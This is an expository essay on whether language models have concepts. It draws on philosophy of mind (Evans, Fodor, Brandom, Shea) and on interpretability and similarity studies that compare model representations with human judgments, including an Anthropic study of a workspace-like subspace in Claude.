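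Gareth Evans held that a thought draws on separate abilities. Someone who thinks that the ball is red uses an ability to think about the ball and an ability to think of things as red. If they can also think that the cube is blue, they have all they need to think that the cube is red and that the ball is blue. This is the generality constraint, which concerns what a thinker can entertain, whether or not they believe it. Evans exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that the number seven is red.

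Many states that track things don't meet the constraint. A frog has an internal state that responds to flies and makes the frog snap at them, but as far as anyone knows, the frog can't use that state to consider whether flies are old or whether there will be flies tomorrow.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar observation to argue against neural networks as theories of the mind. People who understand "Jerry loves Paul" also understand "Paul loves Jerry", a pattern called systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained it by supposing that the mind uses symbols. If symbols for Jerry, Paul and loving are literally parts of the thought that Jerry loves Paul, the thinker already has every part of the thought that Paul loves Jerry. Symbols also explain inference. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but a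 thinker can work this out only by using the same symbol for rabbits in both premises.

Nobody builds such symbols into a neural network. A network could learn a pattern of activity for "Jerry loves Paul" without learning one for "Paul loves Jerry". Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if it learned both, that would be an accident of its training, whereas in a symbolic system it follows from the design. An engineer could make a network imitate symbols and rules, but then the symbols would explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes this as a dilemma in which neural networks either fail to capture systematicity or merely implement a symbolic system.

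Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain human thought. If the question is instead whether language models have concepts, the fact that a model implements symbols would be no objection, because symbols would be the right kind of recombinable elements. The answer depends on whether training has produced such elements.

### Tests of recombination

Language models constantly write new sentences, but they are trained on so much text that it is hard to know which of these resemble sentences in the training data. Researchers therefore train smaller transformers on artificial data and leave out some combinations for testing. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting a familiar word into a familiar structure where it has not appeared before. In a 2022 study, transformers failed almost completely with new structures. For example, after training on sentences in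 which phrases like "on the table" were attached only to the object, they could not attach one to the subject. Later work traced part of this failure to accidental features of the test, and transformers improved considerably once researchers removed those features.

The generality constraint requires only the ability to recombine familiar elements in familiar structures, so even the early results were encouraging on that point. The failures with new structures are more relevant to productivity, the ability to produce and understand an unlimited range of sentences.

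In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, and it learned to work out the rules of a new one from a few examples. It matched human accuracy on new instructions and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than it had seen in training. People are not perfectly systematic either, so whether these failures disqualify the model depends partly on how systematic it has to be.

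Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, looked at internal states as well as behaviour. They took their standard from the later work of Fodor, who held that concepts act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, and form parts of thoughts and of other concepts. He also held that people learn many of their concepts and can share them.

Lovering and Pavlick tested five image-recognition networks, not language models. The pictures belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and either clean or fuzzy edges. The researchers checked four things:

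- whether changing only the shape, say, changed the network's label as it should
- whether a probe for a component such as "horizontal" also worked on classes the probe had not been trained on
- whether the other components remained detectable after the researchers removed one from the activation vector
- whether removing a component spoiled exactly those labels that depended on it

The networks did well on every test except the last, which concerns Fodor's requirement that concepts act as causes. Lovering and Pavlick left open whether the networks meet it, because their method of removing a component erased only its most prominent direction, and a network could have kept using what remained.

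These composite classes are also simpler than most thoughts. A horizontal and fuzzy pattern is the same as a fuzzy and horizontal one, but Jerry can love Paul without Paul loving Jerry.

### The red cube and the blue ball

Suppose a model reads about the red cube and the blue ball and represents the scene by adding up four feature directions. It would get the same total for the blue cube and the red ball:

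red + cube + blue + ball = blue + cube + red + ball

A later layer could recover from this vector that the scene contains a cube, a ball, something red and something blue, but not which object is red. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

A transformer can partly avoid the problem because it keeps a separate vector for each token. Attention can add information about red to the vector at "cube" and information about blue to the vector at "ball". But the problem returns wherever one vector has to represent the whole scene. This seems to happen at full stops, where researchers have found that the vector captures the content of the preceding sentence.

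A model could instead have one feature for red cubes and another for blue balls. With a thousand adjectives and a thousand nouns, it would need a million such features. It could also have a feature for red cubes and none for red balls, the kind of gap the generality constraint rules out.

The binding operation that Zhang and McCoy use to represent who sees whom, known as the tensor product and written ⊗, also keeps the colours apart:

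scene = red ⊗ cube + blue ⊗ ball

To recover the colour of the cube, the model takes the dot product of each shape with "cube" and uses the results as weights on the colours:

colour of the cube = (cube · cube) red + (ball · cube) blue

If the shape vectors have length one and are at right angles, the weights are 1 and 0, so the answer is exactly red. If the dot product of "ball" and "cube" is 0.1, the answer is red with a small amount of blue. The same vector for red would work for cubes, balls and anything else, as the generality constraint requires.

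McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether networks have learned something like this. They fitted an equation of this form to a network's vectors, pairing each element with its position or grammatical role. When they replaced the network's own vector with the one from the equation, the output changed little, both in small networks that manipulate lists and in large language models. They found such structure in all seven language models they examined, and studied one of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

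The structure also affects what the model does. When the input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", McCoy and colleagues could edit the vector so that "clever" modified the object, "lawyer". The model then behaved as if the input had described a clever lawyer.

They fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is their most relevant result for the generality constraint, because there would be no reason to expect it if the model had an unrelated state for each pairing of a word with a role.

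The fit is only approximate. In Zhang and McCoy's similar experiment, the equation accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation in models built to produce one vector for a whole sentence, but much less in ordinary language models. Zhang and McCoy suggest this is because the language models weren't trained to sum up a sentence at its full stop. They chose the words and roles by hand and used sentences with the same pattern, so the result provides little evidence about long or complicated thoughts.

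Models may also use other methods of binding. Millière and Buckner describe a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models in 2023. The model adds one arbitrary vector to its states for an object and its property, and a different vector to its states for the next object and its property. The shared vector links each property to its object, for example red to the cube.

If McCoy and colleagues are right, language models have learned to implement something like symbols without anyone designing them to. Training would favor this, since a model that confused "Jerry loves Paul" with "Paul loves Jerry" would predict text badly, though Fodor and Pylyshyn might still call it an accident of training. Millière and Buckner consider it unsettled whether the models have a symbolic architecture in the full sense, with rules that operate on the symbols. A model could have recombinable elements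 but process them in some other way.

### Brandom's parrot

The philosopher Robert Brandom imagined a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees a red thing. It might be as reliable as any person, but Brandom denied that it has the concept of red. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". For Brandom, to use a concept is to take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who calls something red is committed to what follows from that claim, and other people can ask for the reasons behind it.

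By this standard, same-tracking is not enough for having a concept. A feature that responded to every description of red things but only made the word "red" more probable would fail, as the parrot does.

A text-only language model has nearly the opposite profile. It has never seen anything red, but it can conclude from "The ball is scarlet" that the ball is red and not green. Philosophers who put inference at the centre of concepts therefore have more reason to credit models with concepts than philosophers who start from perception. However, Brandom also required commitment. A chatbot can withdraw a claim when a user points out what follows from it, but it may repeat the claim in its next conversation, so it is unclear whether it was ever committed to the claim.

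### Meaning from conceptual role

According to a related theory, conceptual role semantics, a state gets its meaning from its relations to other states. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this theory to language models. Their example is the concept of a postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see or larger than a house, and stamps that sprout wings and fly the letter to its destination. We have never considered most of these, so we can't have learned the concept by going through the things it refers to. Very roughly, they suggest, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept depends on concepts of payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards introduced a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

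Piantadosi and Hill also use the example of the equation f = ma. Most people cannot say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can think with the equation because it relates the two to each other and to acceleration.

If this is how concepts get their meaning, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters and delivery has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill think models can learn such relations from text because people used their concepts to write it. Similarly, someone could work out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements, because gravity produces them. Piantadosi and Hill reject the criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots" that stitch words together without meaning, because they think models, unlike parrots, have rich and structured internal states that cause what they write.

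They do not claim that models have fully human concepts. They mention that models cannot simulate situations in which their own actions affect their surroundings. They also treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. By this reasoning, a model's concept of coconuts could be meaningful even if it wasn't enough to pick out a coconut on a beach.

Millière and Buckner list several objections to the theory. It is hard to see how relations among internal states could determine what would make a thought true. Putnam's twins, for example, have internal states related in the same ways but refer to different liquids. If every relation matters, any change of belief changes every concept, which is a familiar problem for holism. Ned Block, a leading defender of the theory, also required concepts to mediate between sensory input and behaviour, and a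 language model has neither in the usual sense.

Millière and Buckner's most serious objection is that the statistical relations a model learns might only simulate inferential ones. Some of the evidence Piantadosi and Hill cite is open to this objection because it concerns similarity. Vectors for related words lie close together, including those for "hot" and "cold", but nobody should infer that a hot thing is cold. To show that a model reasons with a concept of stamps, researchers would need to find the relevant internal state, change it and see whether the model's conclusions change to match. Piantadosi and Hill likewise hold that only examining a model's internal states can show what it means by its words.

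### One cause of many inferences

Suppose two systems complete twenty different sentences about the location of the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". One has memorised each sentence separately, and the other uses a single internal state for all of them. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing one stored item in the first system, which affects only one answer, and the shared state in the second, which affects all twenty.

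The philosopher Martin Davies called such a shared state a causal common factor. In 1990 he proposed that a system with one has tacit knowledge, even if it contains no explicit statement of what it knows. Davies doubted that neural networks could qualify. In the networks he had in mind, "coffee" produces one pattern of activity in "drinking coffee" and another in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs share no property that would reliably engage the same mechanism. Budding (2025) replies in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that the patterns need not be identical. Language models represent similar inputs by vectors that lie close together, which can be enough to engage the same mechanism.

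Budding's evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited facts in GPT-J, an early language model, by altering the weights of an MLP module in one of its middle layers. The edit changed the model's answers to paraphrases of the target sentence and left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding reports that a network edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate. This is better evidence of reasoning than the changed answers to paraphrases, because the model connected the altered fact with another fact about Berlin.

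Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where Meng's method had located the fact. A successful edit therefore does not show that the model had stored the fact in the part the researchers edited.

Tacit knowledge is also not enough for having a concept. English speakers tacitly know grammatical rules that they lack the concepts to state. They use this knowledge for little besides forming and understanding sentences, whereas they can use a belief about Paris to plan a holiday or tell a joke. The edits to GPT-J also each targeted a single fact, but a concept of the Eiffel Tower would have to be a common cause of thoughts about its height, age and designer as well as its location.

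### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea's book *Concepts at the Interface* presents a theory in which thinking involves both recombining concepts and using many kinds of stored information. *Distinctively Human*, Fisher's commentary on the book, illustrates this with lavender. Somebody can reason from "Lavender is a purple plant" to "Some plants are purple" without picturing anything. If they wonder whether to plant lavender by the front door, they might picture it there, imagine the bees humming and recall that it grows well in south-facing places. They could then decide without first turning all of this into sentences.

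On Shea's view, the thinker can freely combine a label in working memory with other labels, and the same label also calls up information from systems that specialise in sights, smells, movements, feelings and so on. Shea calls the second capacity plug-and-playability. He adds that the results have to come together in a single connected representation of the imagined situation, which he calls a global playground. The thinker also needs control over the process, including the ability to direct attention and inhibit unwanted responses.

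Fisher argues that language models fail this test because they cannot see, smell or pick lavender, and so cannot simulate doing so. They also seem to have no long-term memory of facts about lavender. In her view, a chatbot asked about planting lavender generates probable text that happens to express such facts, rather than recalling them. She leaves open whether models can share the more abstract side of human reasoning.

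The argument about memory is the weaker of the two. Ferrando and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 extracts a stored attribute from its internal state for a person's name, which at least functions like recall. The argument about simulation is harder to answer for a text-only model. Developers can give models images and connect them to robots, but a model that receives pictures might still be unable to imagine a lavender bush that isn't there.

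Shea discusses the colour experiments in a reply in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*. If a model has learned which colours resemble which, it might have a special-purpose representation of colour in which it could run simulations. Shea leaves this open because it is unclear what would make a computation count as a sensory simulation.

Most of Shea's reply concerns the word "concept", which he treats as a theoretical term that people can define in different ways. A demanding definition would require everything in his account of human thinking. A narrow one might require only that a system can combine representations freely for general purposes, and would probably include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals. But a system could have concepts in that narrow sense and still lack the powerful kinds of inference that people can perform. Shea recommends saying which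 set of capacities one means and what it explains.

Shea began his account of concepts with examples rather than a definition. His examples were the representations that people use when they deliberate. So even free recombination may turn out not to be essential to concepts. If psychologists discovered that people achieve their flexibility in some other way, Shea would conclude that he had been wrong about what concepts are, not that people lack them.

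The difference between models and people still matters despite this reply. Shea thinks that the way people combine general reasoning with simulation helps solve the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant among everything one knows. Someone who pictures the lavender by the door may notice that it would block the path without having thought to check for that. If current chatbots cannot do this, they lack something important, even under a definition by which they have concepts.

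### A workspace in Claude

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of a system inside Claude that resembles working memory in some respects. They started from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness which holds that the brain does most of its work in specialised processes that run in parallel, outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it, and people can report and reason with what is there. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) asks whether some of Claude's internal states play a similar role, and takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

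They searched for states that the model is in a position to put into words. Suppose that a small push to an activation vector, always in the same direction, changes the later score for the word "spider" by 3 in one text, 1 in another and 2 in a third. The average effect is 2. A direction with a high average tends to make the model say "spider" across many contexts, whether or not it does so in this one. The researchers computed such averages for every direction at once, using a thousand prompts and all later positions in each text. The result for each layer is a table of numbers, J, which they apply to an activation vector h:

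score of token y = (J h) · g(y)

As before, g(y) is the model's fixed vector for the token y. (The formula leaves out a step that rescales the vector.) The highest-scoring tokens are words the model is disposed to say. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of such effects. The J-space is their name for the part of the activation space that can be built from a few of these word directions at a time. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activation vectors.

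In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the vector and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

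Exchanging the animals worked only in earlier layers than exchanging the answers did, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number. It is also evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", in which case the exchange would insert the answer directly.

Another experiment comes close to testing whether a single concept is a common cause of many thoughts. The researchers swapped France for China in the model's J-space during prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The same swap made the model give China's capital, language and continent. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the model's top answer matched the swapped-in concept 76 times, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked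 best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space beforehand. Either the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere, or the lens does not capture how it represents them.

The J-space matters only for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and exchanged Spanish for French in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So the model must have other information about the language that it uses for writing but not for answering questions. An earlier example of tracking without a concept was an imagined feature for French text that only helps a model write French. That feature would belong with this other information.

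These states also influence the model's answers far more than would be expected from their size. For 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the researchers built a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part carried about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space values fixed.

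### Limits of the evidence

The lens can find only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. It may miss "sheepdog", and it may list "dog", "Dog" and the French *chien* as if they were separate concepts. A list of words also leaves out how they fit together. If the list contained "red", "cube", "blue" and "ball", we could not tell from it which object the model represents as red.

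Gurnee's team published outside experts' responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long make the point about vocabulary there, and suggest that a true workspace might contain separate states for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. They accept that Claude has a set of states available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that these states form one system. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, through largely unrelated mechanisms.

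Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, are more impressed by the parallel but also point out differences. In the brain, loops of activity keep information in the workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. The J-space also seems to hold about 25 words at a time, while most estimates of human working memory are three or four items. Many of those words are redundant, though, and further analysis suggested that the J-space holds around six distinct ideas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public, so those findings do not rest only on Anthropic's tests of its own models.

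### Does the workspace supply what Shea requires?

Shea's working-memory label has a plausible counterpart in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the lens during the copying. The model could keep a concept active that was unrelated to what it was writing. Swapping France and China showed that various later processes can use the same label, as free recombination requires, though the swaps succeeded in only about half of the trials even at double strength.

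There is also some evidence of control. When the researchers told the model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the lens less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. People show a similar effect when told not to think of a white bear. In another test, which Dehaene and Naccache describe, the model read a passage that implied a country and had to name a different one. Removing the implied country from the early layers of the J-space made the model about five times as likely to name it by mistake, but hardly affected its ability to name the country when asked. The model apparently needed to represent the country to avoid naming it, which resembles inhibition, one of the forms of control Shea lists.

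The closest parallel to plug-and-playability comes from an experiment on counting. The model counts the characters in a line of text to decide where to break it, and this count normally stays out of the J-space. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, number words appeared in the J-space. Altering these words changed the model's answer but had no effect on where it broke lines. A general-purpose system had therefore drawn on information that a specialised process normally uses.

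Retrieving a number still involves much less than imagining lavender by the door. In Shea's account, the thinker uses concepts to set specialised systems to work on an imagined situation, and learns something from how its parts fit together. Researchers could look for this by describing an unfamiliar arrangement of objects to a model and asking about a consequence that the description does not mention, such as whether a door can still open. Because the model might reach the correct answer through general reasoning in words, they would also have to find a representation of the arrangement, move one of the objects within it and check whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

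## Do models organise their concepts as people do?

When Anthropic's researchers replaced France with China inside Claude, they were testing how the model uses a single concept. Psychologists also study how people organise many concepts, for example whether they think a penguin is more like a robin or a seal. If a language model organised thousands of concepts almost as people do, that might be a reason to think it has concepts like ours. Researchers have found a close match in some respects and a poor one in others.

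### Comparing tables of similarities

Researchers can compare how models and people organise concepts using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They choose a set of items, measure the distance between every pair in both the model's activation vectors and people's judgments, and correlate the two tables of distances. They compare relations among items because no entry in an activation vector corresponds to any particular judgment, so the vectors and judgments can't be compared entry by entry.

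Qihui Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, illustrate the idea with pasta, noodles and roses. In this invented example, larger numbers mean that two things are less alike:

| Pair | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta and noodles | 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| noodles and roses | 7 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
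| pasta and roses | 8 | 60 | 50 | 20 |

A rank correlation uses only the order of the distances:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's ranks in the two columns. Model A ranks the pairs as people do, so every d is 0 and the correlation is 1, although its numbers are on a different scale. Model B swaps the order of the last two pairs, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Model C reverses the whole order, so its correlation is −1.

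With three pairs, one random ordering in six would match perfectly, so researchers use many items. A thousand items give 499,500 pairs. Even then, a high correlation can hide disagreements. If half the items are animals and half are tools, most of the variation in distance may come from whether both items in a pair belong to the same group. A system that separated animals from tools but captured nothing about how animals differ would still score fairly well.

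### The convergence claim of 2023

In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) claimed that language models organise concepts more like people do as the models get larger. They compared vectors from about twenty models, including GPT-2 and BERT, with vectors built from Wikidata, a large public database of facts. They used 16,000 common words to fit a map from each model's vectors to Wikidata's, then tested the map on 4,000 other words. With the best model, the right entry was among the 50 nearest for more than 60 per cent of the test words, compared with 1.25 per cent expected by chance. Larger models usually did better.

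Christiansen and colleagues concluded that the models partly understand language. Their result shows that models recover much of the structure of public knowledge from text. But Wikidata records facts, such as which country a city is in, not which cities people find alike. Researchers have to compare models with people to find out whether the models also match human psychology.

### Concepts inferred from descriptions

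An ambiguous word, such as "bat", can stand for more than one concept. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (PNAS), Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used descriptions instead. They gave a model several descriptions with the matching words, followed by a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had it supply the word. They treated the vector from which the model predicted that word as its representation of the concept.

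Their main model was Llama 3 70B, which Meta had trained only to predict text. It named the right object about 80 per cent of the time after one example and 89 per cent after 24. The researchers then compared the model's similarity tables for different numbers of examples. The table for one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the table for 120. For 24 examples the correlation was 0.97, so the model's arrangement of the concepts hardly changed after that point.

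Ningyu Xu and colleagues also compared this arrangement with human judgments, using the simpler system FastText as a baseline:

| Test | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Agreement with people on the odd one out of three objects | 52% | 43% |
| Objects placed in the category people chose | 91% | 78% |

In the odd-one-out test, guessing would score 33 per cent, and the limit is about 68 per cent because people disagree with one another. The model's score was a little over halfway between the two. This result is hard to attribute to memorised answers about words, because the people had judged pictures. The model did worst when people's choices depended on colour or texture.

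The researchers also tested whether the vectors capture scales within a category, such as the speed of animals. Across 52 such scales, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82. The weakest result was for clothing rated by age.

Finally, they used the vectors to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects, fitting a separate linear formula for each small volume of the brain. The predictions were better than chance across much of the visual system, particularly in regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. In the areas that process an image first, vectors derived from people's similarity judgments explained activity that the model's vectors did not.

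The model and the brain evidently share information about which objects are alike, but they could represent it in very different forms. A fitted formula can use any helpful information in the vector, so a vector that recorded only whether a picture showed a face would help to predict activity in a face region. Ningyu Xu and colleagues also point out that a model does not necessarily use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

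### Smelling a flower and kicking a ball

The trouble with colour and texture fits a broader pattern that Qihui Xu and colleagues found in models' explicit ratings. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate 4,442 words on 18 scales. Seven scales covered properties such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, six covered the senses and five covered movement. For the word "flower", a model had to rate how much people experience flowers by smelling them and how much through actions of the torso.

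People disagree about such questions, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between one person and another. They looked for cases with no evidence that the model did worse:

| Type of scale | Comparisons | Model agreed about as well as another person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

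GPT-4 had all six successes on the sensory and motor scales. In the similarity tables, the two OpenAI models matched people only a little less closely on sensory properties than on non-sensory ones, but much less closely on movement. The two Google models matched people much less closely on both.

The non-sensory scales all came from one survey of people, the Glasgow Norms, and the sensory and motor scales all came from another, the Lancaster Norms, so some of the contrast could reflect differences between the surveys. Comparing each model with the people in the same survey makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

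Training on images may explain part of GPT-4's advantage. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the study, notes that GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from pictures as well as text, whereas GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), the correlation with people was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on how easy a thing is to imagine, and 0.27 and 0.76 on how much people experience a thing by sight. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. However, OpenAI had disclosed little about how GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5, so other changes could have contributed.

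*Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a study of how people rate ambiguous words in context, cites evidence that further training on some of the human ratings makes a model's other sensory ratings more accurate. A model can therefore become more human-like about smell without sensory training, by learning what people say about smell. Ciaccio and Rinaldi ask how far anyone can separate sensory experience from language as sources, given how much of that experience people have already put into language.

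### Robins, penguins and compression

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' vectors reflect people's judgements of how typical each item is of its category. They digitised the results of three experiments from the 1970s, two of them by Eleanor Rosch, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They examined more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights. They needed access to the models' vectors, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

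They first had an algorithm sort the items into as many groups as people had used, placing items with nearby vectors together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human categories, the models averaged about 0.45 using the vectors for bare words and about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-Large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, systems from 2013 and 2014 that give each word a fixed vector, did about as well as the newer models. Statistics about neighbouring words therefore seem almost enough to separate categories such as furniture and birds.

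The researchers measured typicality by checking, for example, whether the vector for "robin" is closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". For words presented on their own, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that generate text. The correlation was usually even lower at the layers that best separated categories.

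Shani and colleagues infer that language models miss the structure that makes categories useful to people. This inference depends on how they measured that structure. A vector for "robin" also carries information about spelling, grammar and the words that tend to appear near it, which can outweigh the information about birds. Ningyu Xu's team recovered graded properties such as speed from vectors based on descriptions. Vectors might also contain information about typicality that the overall distance between two words doesn't reveal.

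The study's most striking claim is that models compress their concepts more efficiently than people do. Grouping things together saves information but loses detail. To measure both effects, the researchers scored each grouping C of a set of items X by this quantity, where lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β D

I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that an item's group provides about which item it is. D is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. β, set to 1 here, is the weight on D.

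Suppose a model places four animals along a line, with the robin at 0, the sparrow at 1, the penguin at 4 and the cod at 5. People would group the three birds together and leave the cod on its own. That grouping has an I of 0.81 and a D of 2.17, so L is 2.98. Pairing the robin with the sparrow and the penguin with the cod gives an I of 1 and a D of 0.25, so L is 1.25.

Every model's groups had a lower L than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people keep richer and less compact categories because these help with flexible reasoning. But as the example shows, D uses the model's own distances, and the algorithm that forms the model's groups looks for groups with a small D. Almost any categories from another source, including a zoologist's, would therefore have a higher L. To learn whether human categories are inefficient, researchers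 would also have to score both groupings by distances taken from human judgments. Shani and colleagues found no reliable relation between a model's L and its score on a broad test of knowledge, so L doesn't seem to measure ability either.

### What comes to mind

In the tests so far, researchers chose the items to compare or the scale to use. People also differ in what they think of unprompted. Asked about art, somebody might mention a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, the same instructions that psychologists had given to people. Each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, ten times per noun.

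Another model sorted the answers into sensory or motor content, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. When people re-sorted the answers of three leading models, the results barely changed. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer answers about emotions and internal states.

The researchers then measured whether the models and people used each type of answer for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second experiment, with 236 abstract words and different types of answer, the corresponding figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and all the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

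Given that last finding, models may be becoming more like one another without becoming more like people in every respect. Ningyu Xu's team had found that more capable models arrange concepts more alike, and that how closely a model's arrangement matched Llama 3 70B's predicted its scores on tests of language and reasoning.

When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or colour, the gap mostly closed. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated limit of 0.89, and larger models did better. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's Gemma models that track sensory and social content. Strengthening one of these features made the model list more properties of the matching type. So the models have much of the relevant information but do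 not produce it when people would.

The limits of 0.97 and 0.91 come from comparing groups of people, whose individual quirks largely cancel out. Ten lists from one model may be more like ten lists from one person, which would match a group's lists less closely than another group's would. The psychologists behind the first experiment also used German words, whereas the models received them in English. And a chatbot trained to be informative may respond to the request with something like a dictionary entry. None of this obviously explains why so many models from different companies differ from people in the same direction.

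### Copying human judgments

Language models learn from text in which people have compared, classified and described nearly everything, so we should expect some agreement between their groupings and ours whether or not the models have concepts. A thesaurus also groups words much as people do, because people compiled it, but it has no concepts. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring a human-like mind from human-like performance. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, as one might see a face in a cloud.

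The models' training data could also have included the surveys themselves, since the Glasgow and Lancaster ratings had both been published by 2020. But memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because a model that had memorised both surveys would have done as well on movement as on emotion.

Yet a system can have concepts even if it learned them from other people's judgments. A child who learns from adults that whales are not fish is also copying a human judgment, and still acquires a concept of whales. Unlike the thesaurus, the child can then place new things in the arrangement, and Llama 3 70B could place an object from a description. The remaining question is whether the model's reasoning depends on the arrangement, as Williams's condition for exploiting a structural correspondence requires. Researchers could test this by moving the model's representation of a penguin closer to those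 of fish and checking whether the model then became more likely to infer that penguins have the traits of fish.

### Different from people in what way?

We also can't safely infer that a model has no concepts because its organisation differs from people's. Ningyu Xu's team cite evidence that people blind from birth differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour, yet few would conclude that they have no concept of red. Someone who has never kicked a ball may also give the word "kick" unusual ratings. In Millikan's terms, similarity studies compare conceptions, which can differ greatly even when the concepts refer to the same thing.

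The differences matter more for theories that derive a concept's meaning from its relations to other concepts. If models connect "justice" mainly with other words and people connect it with feelings and events, the word may have a somewhat different meaning for each. But even on these theories, such differences would show that models have different concepts from ours, not that they have none.

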